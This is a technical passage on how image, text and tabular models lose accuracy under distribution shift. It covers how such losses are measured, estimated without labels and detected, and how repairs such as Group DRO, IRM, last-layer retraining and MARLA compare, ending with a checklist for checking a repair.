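The overall figure of 70% doesn't show which group got worse. Both might have lost nine points, or night photographs alone might have lost 18, perhaps because the new site is darker. In the second case, the split between causes also depends on the order of the calculation:

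| Order of calculation | Points lost to the new mix | Points lost within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Change the mix first | 15.2 | 9.0 |
| Change the accuracies first | 22.4 | 1.8 |

Both rows are correct. The loss within the night group matters little when night photographs are rare and much more when they are common. An evaluator should therefore state the order used, and preferably give each group's accuracy before and after the change.

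Measuring the effect requires enough labels. With 100 labelled photographs, a measured accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about nine points, which is as large as the effect itself. With 1,000, the margin is about three points.

The choice of groups also matters, because a change in the mix of finer groups looks like a change within a coarse one. For example, a "night" group might include both clear and foggy nights, with more foggy ones at the new site. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) grouped images by how much they confused a model, and identified a shift towards the more confusing groups as a major source of lost accuracy. This grouping does not explain what makes those images confusing. Whether the mix or the images within a group changed also affects the remedy, since reweighting the training data can address a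 change in the mix but not a new kind of fog.

### Why the better model usually stays better

Developers often can't test on the new data, so they choose the model with the highest accuracy on the old data. Well-known results support this choice. Researchers built ImageNet-V2, a new test set for ImageNet models, by imitating the original collection process as closely as they could. Models scored lower on it, but those that had done better on the old test generally did better on the new one. Taori and colleagues (2020) and Miller and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern, called accuracy on the line, across many shifts, including some from WILDS, a 2021 collection of real shifts such as tissue slides from new hospitals and wildlife photographs from new cameras.

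The line appears after a transformation, Φ⁻¹, that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. It turns accuracies of 50%, 84% and 97.7% into about 0, 1 and 2. Accuracy on the line holds if, for some constant a and small ε, every model satisfies

|Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) − a Φ⁻¹(out-of-distribution accuracy)| ≤ ε.

If a is positive, a model that does better on familiar data also does better on shifted data. The drop can still be large, since every model can lose 20 points and keep its rank. The relation has been observed but is not guaranteed. It does not hold in the cow and camel example, where the model that uses the background beats the model that uses shape on familiar data but does worse than it in the new region.

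*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models that make predictions about the rows of a table after seeing labelled rows as examples. It used three data sets, on loan repayment, lead in children's blood, and voting in American elections. Gaps in AUC between familiar and shifted data ranged from 0.003 to 0.060. As usual, models with higher scores on familiar data tended to score higher on shifted data.

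The pattern was weaker on the loan data, where two versions of the TabICL model had the best scores on the shifted test set but middling scores on the familiar one. Loza and colleagues attribute the drop on that data set to label shift. But AUC does not depend on the proportion of positive cases, so label shift alone would not change it. Either the borrowers also differ in some other way, or the gap is partly noise, which is possible because the familiar test set had only 278 people. Two of the nine models needed too much computing to run on the voting data.

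### What pooled data can hide

Suppose model A scores 90% on familiar data and model B scores 95%. The shifted test set has 700 ordinary photographs and 300 with a misleading cue:

| | Ordinary (700) | Misleading cue (300) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 60% | 74% |
| Model B | 90% | 50% | 78% |

The pooled scores are consistent with accuracy on the line. But B is worse on the 300 photographs where its shortcut fails, which shows up only when those photographs are scored separately.

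Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such subsets in standard benchmarks. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per data set and recorded which shifted examples each model got right. An optimiser then searched for a subset of a given size on which accuracy had the most negative correlation with accuracy on familiar data. They checked the correlation on models that the search had not used. The table gives the largest subset they report with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower:

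| Data | Size of subset | Share of the shifted test set |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments about different demographic groups | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides from one new hospital | 60,000 | 41% |
| Wildlife photographs from a new camera | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches, after training on other picture styles | 250 | 6% |

For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole test set and −0.60 in the subset.

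Several checks address the concern that a search for negative correlations will always find some. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the negative correlation in the selected subsets. The result also held when the search used some network families and the check used others, although the correlations changed in strength. In the wildlife data, the selected photographs tended to show partly hidden animals or come from infrared cameras.

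The cause is less certain than the pattern. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute the pattern to spurious correlations, but hospitals that label X-rays differently could produce a similar one, because a model that had learned one hospital's conventions well would score worse under another's. One version of the paper says that the usual correlation is often an artifact of pooling, while the conference abstract says more cautiously that it "can be an artifact".

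Noisy labels can reverse the relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data, even when no subset is selected. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), models learned to classify handwritten digits from training data with a misleading colour and some wrong labels. Models that did better on familiar data also did better on shifted data when few labels were wrong, but did worse when many were. The relation stayed positive when training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong labels.

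### One shifted test is a poor substitute for another

A model that does well on one out-of-distribution test may do poorly on another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, using language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned several sizes of two model families, OPT and OLMo2, on one data set and tested them on seven others at many points during training.

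Scores on any two test sets tend to rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, the researchers predicted each shifted score from the in-distribution score at the same point in training, and kept the difference:

e = actual shifted score − predicted shifted score.

Suppose a model's current in-distribution score predicts 70% on test A and 60% on test B, but the model gets 74% and 57%. The differences are +4 and −3 percentage points. The partial correlation between the tests is the correlation between these differences over the course of training. A positive value means a model that does better than expected on A also tends to do better than expected on B.

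There was no general pattern. Scores on the same two tests could have a positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models were no more consistent. Which model was more robust also depended on the test. After training on the same data set, the largest OPT model scored 76.8% on a test built from science questions, and the largest OLMo2 model scored 60.7%. On PAWS, which uses pairs of sentences with very similar wording, OPT scored 49.7%, about the 50% expected from guessing, and OLMo2 scored 69.6%.

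The models learned from at most 128 examples, in three training runs, on a single kind of task, so some of the disagreement may be noise. The disagreement is still a reason to choose test sets that resemble the expected shift. Similar reversals occurred on the robot benchmark, where FastWAM scored 97.8% to π0.5's 93.3% under normal conditions, but 70.1% to π0.5's 73.8% when conditions changed during the task.

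### Estimating accuracy without labels

An evaluator often has plenty of new inputs but no labels for them. Several methods try to estimate accuracy from the model's behaviour on those inputs:

- **Thresholded confidence.** Choose a confidence level that the model exceeds as often as it is right on familiar data. If it is right 90% of the time, choose the level that 90% of its answers exceed. If only 75% of its answers exceed that level on new data, the estimate is 75%.
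- **Agreement between models.** When accuracy on the line holds, the rate at which two models give the same answer tends to follow the same line as accuracy. Agreement needs no labels, so it can supply the line's slope and intercept, and in-distribution accuracy then gives the estimate.
- **Stability.** Alter each new image slightly and count how often the answer stays the same.
- **Predicted labels.** Compare the mix of labels that the model predicts on new data with the true mix in familiar data, and treat a larger difference as a sign of lower accuracy.

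Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten such methods with 1,444 models on 29 shifted data sets. They scored each method by the rank correlation between its estimates and the models' true accuracies, where 1 is perfect. The table shows the four strongest methods overall, one of each kind above:

| Shifted data | Confidence | Agreement | Stability | Predicted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
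| Small photographs with artificial corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Objects on new backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | −0.51 | 0.67 |
| Water birds on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.19 | −0.88 |
| Chest X-rays of women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 | −0.85 |

The methods do very well on the artificial corruptions that earlier papers mostly used, but they can give misleading results on the last three rows. A developer who used predicted labels to pick a model for water birds on land would tend to pick one of the worst.

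Part of that failure comes from how Yu and colleagues built the test. In the last two rows, every example has the same correct label, so a perfect model would predict a very different mix of labels from the one in familiar data. The predicted-labels method would give that model a lower score even though its predictions were correct. But this doesn't explain the poor results for confidence. When they tested single categories in a data set without a strong spurious cue, confidence had rank correlations of 0.74–0.88, which supports their view that spurious cues are the main cause.

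The cow and camel example shows why. Half the photographs have grass and half have sand, both in training and in the new region. Only the pairing of backgrounds with animals has changed. The background reader's answers and confidence depend only on the background, so their distribution is the same as before. Its accuracy has fallen from 95% to 50%, but no method that uses only its outputs could detect the drop. Comparing it with a second background reader would not help, because the two would always agree. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found a milder form of this problem. When the data contained a spurious correlation, agreement between models no longer matched their accuracy, and the agreement curve lay above the accuracy curve.

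### Detecting a change is different from detecting harm

Developers often monitor the inputs to a deployed model and raise an alarm when they stop resembling the training data. If the wildlife classifier were 94% accurate both by day and by night, a move from 10% to 50% night photographs would set off any such alarm without reducing its accuracy. A concept shift, such as a revision of psychiatric diagnostic criteria, would make a diagnostic model wrong without setting off the alarm.

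Detectors for single inputs have a related weakness. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) cites an argument by Li and colleagues (2025) that a detector built only from familiar classes can measure whether an input's features are unusual, but not whether the input comes from a different source. In a photograph of a cow on sand, for example, only the combination is unusual. A model's confidence is not a reliable signal either. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) describes evidence that real artefacts in an image can leave a model as confident as it is on ordinary images.

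The type of shift alone does not determine whether a model's accuracy will fall. *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that classify computer programs on programs with a different syntactic structure from those in training. Accuracy fell by 12.6–15.7 points on one collection of Python programs, but the same kind of shift raised it by 1.2–2.1 points on another.

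The best of nine detectors distinguished the restructured programs from familiar ones with an AUC of 0.585, little better than guessing. The detectors' AUCs are averages over five data sets, including some where the shift did little damage, so they do not measure detection on the worst-hit collection alone. But programs from a different time period were about as easy to detect, with a best AUC of 0.574, even though accuracy on that same collection rose by 1.1–1.6 points for them. The detectors' scores therefore gave almost no indication of which change was harmful.

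Some harmful shifts were much easier to detect. Models that search for programs matching a description performed much worse when the names and other words in the code were changed. The score of the best match separated the changed programs from familiar ones with an AUC of 0.873. For program translation, one signal reached an AUC of 0.993 when the programming languages changed. However, that signal measures how low a probability the model gives the correct translation, so it can't be computed in normal use, when the correct translation is unknown.

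A more accurate model can be harder to monitor. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found that as image classifiers became more accurate on familiar data, detection of unfamiliar data, averaged over many methods, first improved and then got worse. A developer who replaces a model should therefore retest the detection method with the new one.

### Alarms that ignore harmless change

Some monitors try to react only to changes that reduce accuracy. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, built one called D3M on the idea that rules which agree on familiar data will disagree where the training data did not settle the answer. It works as follows:

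1. Train the model with a final layer that represents a range of plausible weights instead of a single set.
2. Draw a batch of familiar inputs. Sample many versions of the final layer, and record the highest rate at which any version's answers disagree with the main model's.
3. Repeat this for many batches to learn how much disagreement is normal.
4. In use, calculate the same figure for each new batch, and raise an alarm if it exceeds, say, 90% of the normal figures.

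With the threshold at 90%, about one batch in ten will cause a false alarm when nothing has changed. For a hospital that checks weekly, that is about five a year.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. With batches of 50, it detected the shift 99% of the time for tissue slides from a new hospital, 74% for a re-collected set of small photographs, and 69% for heart patients at other hospitals. The heart result had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across training runs. A simpler test, which trains a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, detected the heart shift 98% of the time but the photograph shift only 4%.

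They then trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days. The patients in later records were different, but the model's accuracy fell little or not at all. D3M raised few alarms on these records, while other methods raised more. When they instead trained a model on adults aged 18–52 and added older patients to the test data, accuracy fell clearly and all the methods detected the change.

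D3M can only detect uncertainty that appears as disagreement between the predictions of its sampled versions. These versions share everything except the final layer, so if the shared part has learned only the background, their predictions for a cow on sand will agree. The formal guarantees also depend on assumptions about the shift that an evaluator can't confirm without labels.

Such a monitor is therefore most useful for deciding when to collect labels. Some labels should come from a random sample of current inputs, which gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy whether or not an alarm has sounded. Others should come from the combinations that a suspected shortcut would get wrong, because a random sample may contain very few of them. Sometimes labels become available without extra work. The hospital learns after two weeks which of its 14-day predictions were right, so it needs the alarm only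 to detect problems before those outcomes are known.

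## Repairing a model and checking the repair

The right remedy depends on the fault. Sometimes it lies in the form of the input, as with Liu and colleagues' orbit model. The table matches the other main remedies to the faults they address:

| Fault | Remedy | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of groups will change | Weight the training examples | Each group's share before and after, and examples of every group |
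| The model fails on a known group | Train for the worst group | A group label for every training example |
| A cue is more reliable in some places than in others | Penalise rules that are not optimal everywhere | Data from several places where the cue's reliability differs |
| The model encodes the right feature but relies on another | Retrain the last layer | A small balanced data set, preferably one the model has not seen |
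| The model has neglected the right feature | Model the whole input, or add examples that break the shortcut | More computing, or someone who can label the new examples |
| Inputs are of a new kind, or labels have changed meaning | Collect new labelled data | New labelled data |

### Weighting the examples

Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training example by

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

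which is how much more common that kind of input will be in use than it was in training. If only the mix of groups changes, the weight is a group's new share divided by its old one. For the wildlife classifier, whose share of night photographs rises from 10% to 50%, a daytime photograph gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, and a night photograph gets 0.5 / 0.1 = 5.

The price is precision, because half of the total weight now rests on a tenth of the photographs. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted examples would give an equally precise average:

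n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

For 1,000 photographs, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (900 × 0.556² + 100 × 5²), or 360. If the original mix had been 99 to 1, it would be about 40. If there had been no night photographs, their weight would be infinite and the method would not apply.

For the cows and camels, weighting the photographs with clashing backgrounds up to half of the total weight means the background predicts the animal correctly only 50% of the time, so shape becomes the better cue. But a network with enough capacity can still memorise the exceptions. Giving an example a weight of 5 is like including it five times, and the extra copies don't change the maximum-margin rule. Weighting may therefore do little for a large network that trains until it fits every example. Müller and Berens's rebalanced X-ray network improved a great deal, but it converged after only two passes through the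 data, which left little time for memorising.

### Training for the worst group

Weighting requires a forecast of the new mix. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019, does without one. It looks for the model h whose loss on its worst group is lowest:

minimise over h: max over groups g of R_g(h),

where R_g is the average loss on group g. A model that reads only the background gets every clashing photograph wrong, so its worst-group error is 100%. One that reads shape has an error of 10% in both groups. Group DRO prefers shape even though the clashing photographs make up only 5% of the data.

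At each step, the usual algorithm updates the model on all groups but gives more weight to those that have had high losses (Delzer and Bender, 2026, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*). A large network can memorise the small groups, which brings every group's training loss close to zero and leaves the algorithm nothing to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined the method with a strong penalty on large network weights and stopped training early. They also gave small groups more weight by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a setting. With C = 1, this adds 0.35 for a group of 8 examples and 0.05 for a group of 392.

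Group DRO protects only the groups on its list. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove that every population has at least one group whose omission has one of two results. Either an ordinary model already solves the Group DRO problem for the remaining groups, or some solution to that problem does worse on the omitted group than an ordinary model would.

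### Penalising rules that hold in only some places

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, compares data from several environments, such as different hospitals or regions. It looks for features for which the same final classifier is the best one in every environment. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) explains that this is hard to solve directly, so developers use a simpler version. It minimises

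Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ (dR_e(wΦ)/dw)² ], evaluated at w = 1,

where Φ is the model's score, R_e is the loss in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative is zero if making the model slightly more or less confident would not reduce its loss in that environment.

Suppose the background predicts the animal correctly in 98% of photographs from one region and 88% from another, while shape predicts it correctly in 90% from each. With equal numbers of photographs from the two regions, the background is correct 93% of the time, so ordinary training favours it. But a model relying on the background should be 98% confident in the first region and 88% confident in the second, so any single confidence level incurs a penalty. A model relying on shape should be 90% confident in both regions, so it can use one confidence level without a penalty.

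The method depends on that difference between regions. If the background matched 95% of the time in both, a rule based on it would also incur no penalty, so IRM would keep the shortcut.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) has a mixed record in practice. Cheng et al. (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, report that a variant called V-REx, which penalises differences in loss between environments, is more stable than IRM. They also note that IRM can fail, depending on the number of environments and the number of dimensions the spurious features occupy. According to *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Dranker and colleagues (2021) found that IRM did little better than ordinary training at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

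In one of the tests by Gourabathina and colleagues, IRM raised worst-group accuracy on chest X-rays from 41.7% to 71.4%, with groups defined by patients' race. But retraining the classifier on equal numbers of each diagnosis gave 71.1% without using race in training. Much of IRM's apparent gain may therefore have come from correcting an imbalance between diagnoses rather than from finding an invariant rule.

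### Retraining only the last layer

Most classifiers end in a layer that computes w·φ(x) + b, a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs φ(x) plus a constant b. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2022, freezes φ and retrains only w and b on a small data set with the same number of examples in every group.

When DFR works, the fault must have been in the old output layer, which relied on the background even though the frozen layers already encoded the animal's shape in a form that a weighted sum can use, unless the new layer uses some third cue. An evaluator can check for a third cue with the conflict and suppression tests. If there is none, the fault resembles the errors that Veikherman and colleagues found in models that had the visual evidence but did not use it.

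DFR cannot supply a feature that the frozen layers lack, so its success should depend on what the network learned first. Gourabathina and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet. On photographs of land birds and water birds with misleading backgrounds, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 89.0%. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) used networks that started from random weights. Their worst-group accuracy on the same task was 31.6% with class balancing and 32.2% with ordinary training. The most likely reason for the difference between the studies is that the first network had already learned to encode birds from ImageNet. But the studies differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

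A failed attempt doesn't prove that the feature is missing. Delzer and Bender had only eight training images in each of their smallest groups, so DFR had 32 images to learn from. In most cases the network had memorised all 32 and already classified them correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer barely changed. On a data set of ovarian follicles with 93 images per group, the network classified 81.6% of the retraining images correctly before DFR, and DFR raised its average accuracy across the test groups from 72.5% to 82.7%. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend keeping the retraining images out of the original training, which would prevent the network from memorising them beforehand.

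### Modelling the input as well as the label

An ordinary classifier learns p(y | x), so it can largely stop learning once the background gives it the right answer on most photographs. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), how likely each input is for a given label, and then chooses the label with the highest

p(x | y) p(y).

To do well at this it has to account for the whole photograph, so it can't stop learning when it has learned the background.

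Li and colleagues built such classifiers from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To classify a photograph as a cow or a camel, they add noise to it and use the model to remove the noise twice, once with the label "cow" and once with the label "camel". They repeat this for 100 samples of noise and choose the label with the smaller average error. For text, they put a marker for the label in front of the passage and choose the label that makes the passage most probable.

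The table compares these classifiers with ordinary ones that also started from random weights. The shifted score is accuracy on the worst group or on data from a new source, in percent:

| Data | Ordinary, familiar | Generative, familiar | Ordinary, shifted | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water birds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 79.4 |
| Hair colour in celebrity photographs | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 69.4 |
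| Tissue slides | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| Satellite images | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 35.8 |
| Toxic online comments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 61.4 |

Li and colleagues chose all settings by accuracy on familiar data, without using knowledge of the shift. When they checked the explanation on the online comments, the ordinary classifier's gradient on the majority group quickly vanished, while the generative classifier's did not. Training an ordinary classifier to also predict the text, without giving it the label first, made no difference. Model size does not explain the results, since larger ordinary networks did no better and the generative text model was smaller than the model it beat.

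The generative classifier's advantage is less clear on two of the five data sets. On hair colour, an ordinary network trained with balanced classes scored 68.9% on the worst group, almost the same as the generative classifier, and was more accurate on familiar data (94.1%). On the comments, the balanced network scored 58.1% on the worst group and 90.1% overall, while the generative classifier scored about three points higher on the worst group and about ten points lower overall. Developers who can start from a pretrained network may also have better options, since DFR scored 89.0% on the birds, compared with 79.4% for the generative classifier.

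A generative classifier still relies on a shortcut if the shortcut is the more consistent cue. Li and colleagues show this with linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative method, on artificial data. The true cue averages +1 or −1 depending on the label, with standard deviation σ, and the shortcut is right 90% of the time. The method weights each cue by the difference between its class averages divided by its variance within a class. By our calculation, with unlimited data the true cue contributes about 2/σ² to the score and the shortcut about 4.4, whatever the shortcut's size. The true cue's contribution falls from 89 when σ is 0.15, where the shortcut hardly matters, to 5.6 when σ is 0.6. At the higher noise level, Li and colleagues found that the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data.

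In the cow and camel example, even a perfect generative classifier would rely on the background, because Bayes' rule would give it the same p(y | x) that a perfect ordinary classifier learns. Generative classifiers also currently require an impractical amount of computation, according to Li and colleagues. With two labels and 100 noise samples, each photograph needs 200 passes through the network.

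### Which repairs worked best in a direct comparison

Delzer and Bender compared Group DRO and DFR with three newer methods that use explanations of the model's answers. Two of these begin by finding the direction v in the network's activity that separates images with the misleading cue from images without it:

- **P-ClArC** gives every image the same value along that direction. It replaces the activity a with a − v(v·(a − z)), where v has length 1 and z is the average activity for images without the cue.
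- **RR-ClArC** retrains the network with a penalty, λ(∇f·v)², on how strongly its output f responds to a change in that direction.
- **Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD)** edits each image until the model changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the image really shows the other class. If not, the edited image joins the training data with its original label. For a model that reads backgrounds, this tends to produce cows on sand, labelled "cow".

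In eight of the nine tests, each data set had 1,000 images for training and validation, and the cue matched the label 98% of the time in one or both classes. The ninth used the follicles, where a follicle's size is a misleading but natural sign of its maturity. Delzer and Bender averaged accuracy over the groups so that each counted equally. The table gives our average of their nine results, the follicle result, and the worst-group accuracy on the follicles, in percent:

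| Method | Average over nine tests | Follicles, average of groups | Follicles, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 64.7 | 72.5 | 48.1 |
| DFR | 68.8 | 82.7 | 70.8 |
| Group DRO | 71.3 | 79.2 | 66.7 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2 | 76.6 | 66.7 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9 | 79.8 | 66.7 |
| CFKD | 84.1 | 83.9 | 66.7 |

CFKD came first in six tests, but the comparison favoured it. Bender helped devise the method, and its teacher was a network trained on data without the misleading correlation. None of the other methods had such a teacher. DFR had no unseen images to learn from, and Group DRO was used to repair a finished network instead of training a new one. On one version of a tissue data set, CFKD left average group accuracy unchanged and reduced the worst group's accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. The older methods look weak in this comparison partly because the groups were so small. In the follicle test,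 where data were less scarce, DFR came within about a point of CFKD and had the best worst-group score.

Explanations can also guide training for rare classes, where a network is especially likely to rely on the background because the few examples often share a setting. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses heat maps that show which parts of an image support an answer. For an image of a speedboat, the network's map for "speedboat" may cover the sea, while its maps for similar common classes cover the boat. The method trains the "speedboat" map to resemble the others and favors compact, continuous maps. Favoring compact maps suits shortcuts that fill the background, but it might not catch a small one, such as the metal token in a chest X-ray, because its map would also be compact.

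### Separating the cue from the diagnosis

Feature disentanglement tries to keep the misleading cue out of the activity that the diagnosis depends on. Müller and Berens split a network's final representation into two halves, z₁ for the diagnosis and z₂ for the cue, and minimised

classification loss + λ D(z₁, z₂),

where D measures how much the halves depend on each other. They tried several measures, including distance correlation and an estimate of mutual information by a second network (MINE). Training required a label for the cue on every image. The table gives AUC on test sets that reversed the link between cue and diagnosis, and how often a simple classifier could recover the cue from z₁, where 50% is chance:

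| Training | X-rays: AUC | X-rays: sex recovered | Retinal scans: AUC | Retinal scans: artefact recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.46 | 85% | 0.74 | 84% |
| Rebalanced data | 0.84 | 67% | 0.90 | 80% |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 76% | 0.88 | 77% |
| Distance correlation and rebalanced data | 0.85 | 54% | 0.98 | 55% |
| MINE | 0.85 | 52% | 0.97 | 53% |

Müller and Berens conclude that rebalancing and disentanglement work best together. The results on retinal scans support this, but rebalancing alone did practically as well on the X-rays. Another method, which trained the network to make the cue unpredictable, reached only 0.72 on the X-rays even with rebalancing.

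Distance correlation probably needed rebalanced data because the labels themselves were correlated. If sex matches the diagnosis 95% of the time, two halves that represent them correctly will also be correlated, so the penalty discourages correct representations. This can't be the whole explanation, because MINE did well without rebalancing. But MINE took 52 minutes to converge on the X-rays, compared with 3 for distance correlation with rebalancing.

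The artefact was still easy to recover after rebalancing. The diagnosis may no longer have depended on it, but a developer who later retrains the last layer on new data could bring the shortcut back.

### Repair without group labels

Gourabathina and colleagues designed a method called MARLA for cases where nobody knows which groups matter. It starts with an ordinary classifier and works as follows:

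1. Set aside a fifth of the training data. For each example in it, calculate u, the total probability that the classifier gives to wrong labels.
2. Weight each example in proportion to e^(γu). With γ = 4, an example with u = 0.9 counts about 25 times as much as one with u = 0.1.
3. Find the k directions in which the network's activity varies most across the weighted examples. Put them in a matrix V.
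4. Add a correction, AᵀVᵀφ(x), to the classifier's scores, and train only the small matrix A.

Restricting the correction to a few directions leaves less room for memorising. On chest X-rays, MARLA reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.3%, compared with 56.4% for retraining the whole last layer without this restriction.

Without any group labels, MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven data sets. On the hair-colour task it scored 82.8%, compared with 57.6% for ordinary training, and average accuracy stayed at about 95%. When the developers knew only some of the relevant groups, it ranked first in six of nine tests. But like DFR, it works on the final layer, so it can't recover a feature that the network never encoded. It also gives high weight to examples with wrong labels, since a good classifier will assign those labels a low probability.

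### How a repair can look better than it is

Many methods described as not needing group labels still use them to choose their settings. Just Train Twice, for example, trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. On the hair-colour task, its inventors reported a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% after tuning with group labels. When Gourabathina and colleagues tuned it without them, it scored 48.3%, which is worse than no repair. Some of the gap may come from differences between the two implementations.

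A repair can also damage a model that had little wrong with it. On records of heart patients, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 93.3%. When tuned without group labels, Just Train Twice reduced this to 67.2%, and a method that reweights the last layer's training examples by their loss reduced it to 52.7%.

Tuning with group labels is unreliable too if the groups are tiny. In most of Delzer and Bender's tests, the smallest groups had two validation images each, so a group's measured accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. On one hair-colour test, applying P-ClArC at the first layer of the network scored best in validation, although the sixth layer gave the best test result.

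They also tried to infer the groups by clustering heat maps of what the network had relied on. This worked almost perfectly on artificial squares with a bright or dark background. When the misleading cue was a watermark, only 6 of the 30 images assigned to one rare group had the right watermark label. For the hair-colour data, where gender was the intended misleading cue, the clusters often followed the background colour instead. Background colour may have been a real but unplanned shortcut, which a repair aimed at gender would have missed.

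Removing one shortcut can also make a network rely on another. Müller and Berens cite work by DeGrave and colleagues (2021) on detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays, where almost all the positive images in one data set came from a single source. Many features of an image can reveal its source, such as side markers, annotations and borders, so when a developer removes one cue, the network can rely on another. It would still pass a test that reverses only the cue the developer removed.

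Finally, a repair often lowers average accuracy, which need not mean that it has failed. A cow and camel classifier that switches from background to shape loses five points on photographs like those in training, but the switch is worthwhile if the background will match the animal less than 90% of the time in use. On the chest X-rays, MARLA's 34-point gain for the worst group came with a fall in average accuracy from 88.6% to 79.6%. A developer who reported only one of these changes would mislead readers about the trade-off.

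### Checking a repair

The following procedure guards against these problems:

1. **Lock away a shifted test set.** Before starting the repair, set aside labelled data from a place or period that will play no part in training, tuning or the choice of method. If the developers tune on data from one new hospital, the locked set should come from another.
2. **Tune only with information that will be available.** Record whether group labels influenced any setting. Make sure the validation set has enough examples of each known group to distinguish the candidates.
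3. **Include simple competitors.** Compare the repaired model with the original and with one trained on balanced classes or groups. Give each the same amount of tuning and several training runs.
4. **Break the link, then reverse it.** Test each model on data where the cue matches the label as in training, where it carries no information, and where it points to the wrong answer. The repaired model's scores should stay close together.
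5. **Look for a replacement shortcut.** Repeat the conflict and suppression tests on other cues, and examine the errors that the repaired model makes but the original did not.
6. **Open the locked set once.** Report average accuracy, worst-group accuracy, and the accuracy and size of every group, for both the original and the repaired model. The sizes matter because the worst group is often small. The follicle test set had only about 150 images in total, and four of the five repairs got exactly the same worst-group score on it. If the developers change the model after seeing these results, they need a new locked set for the next check.
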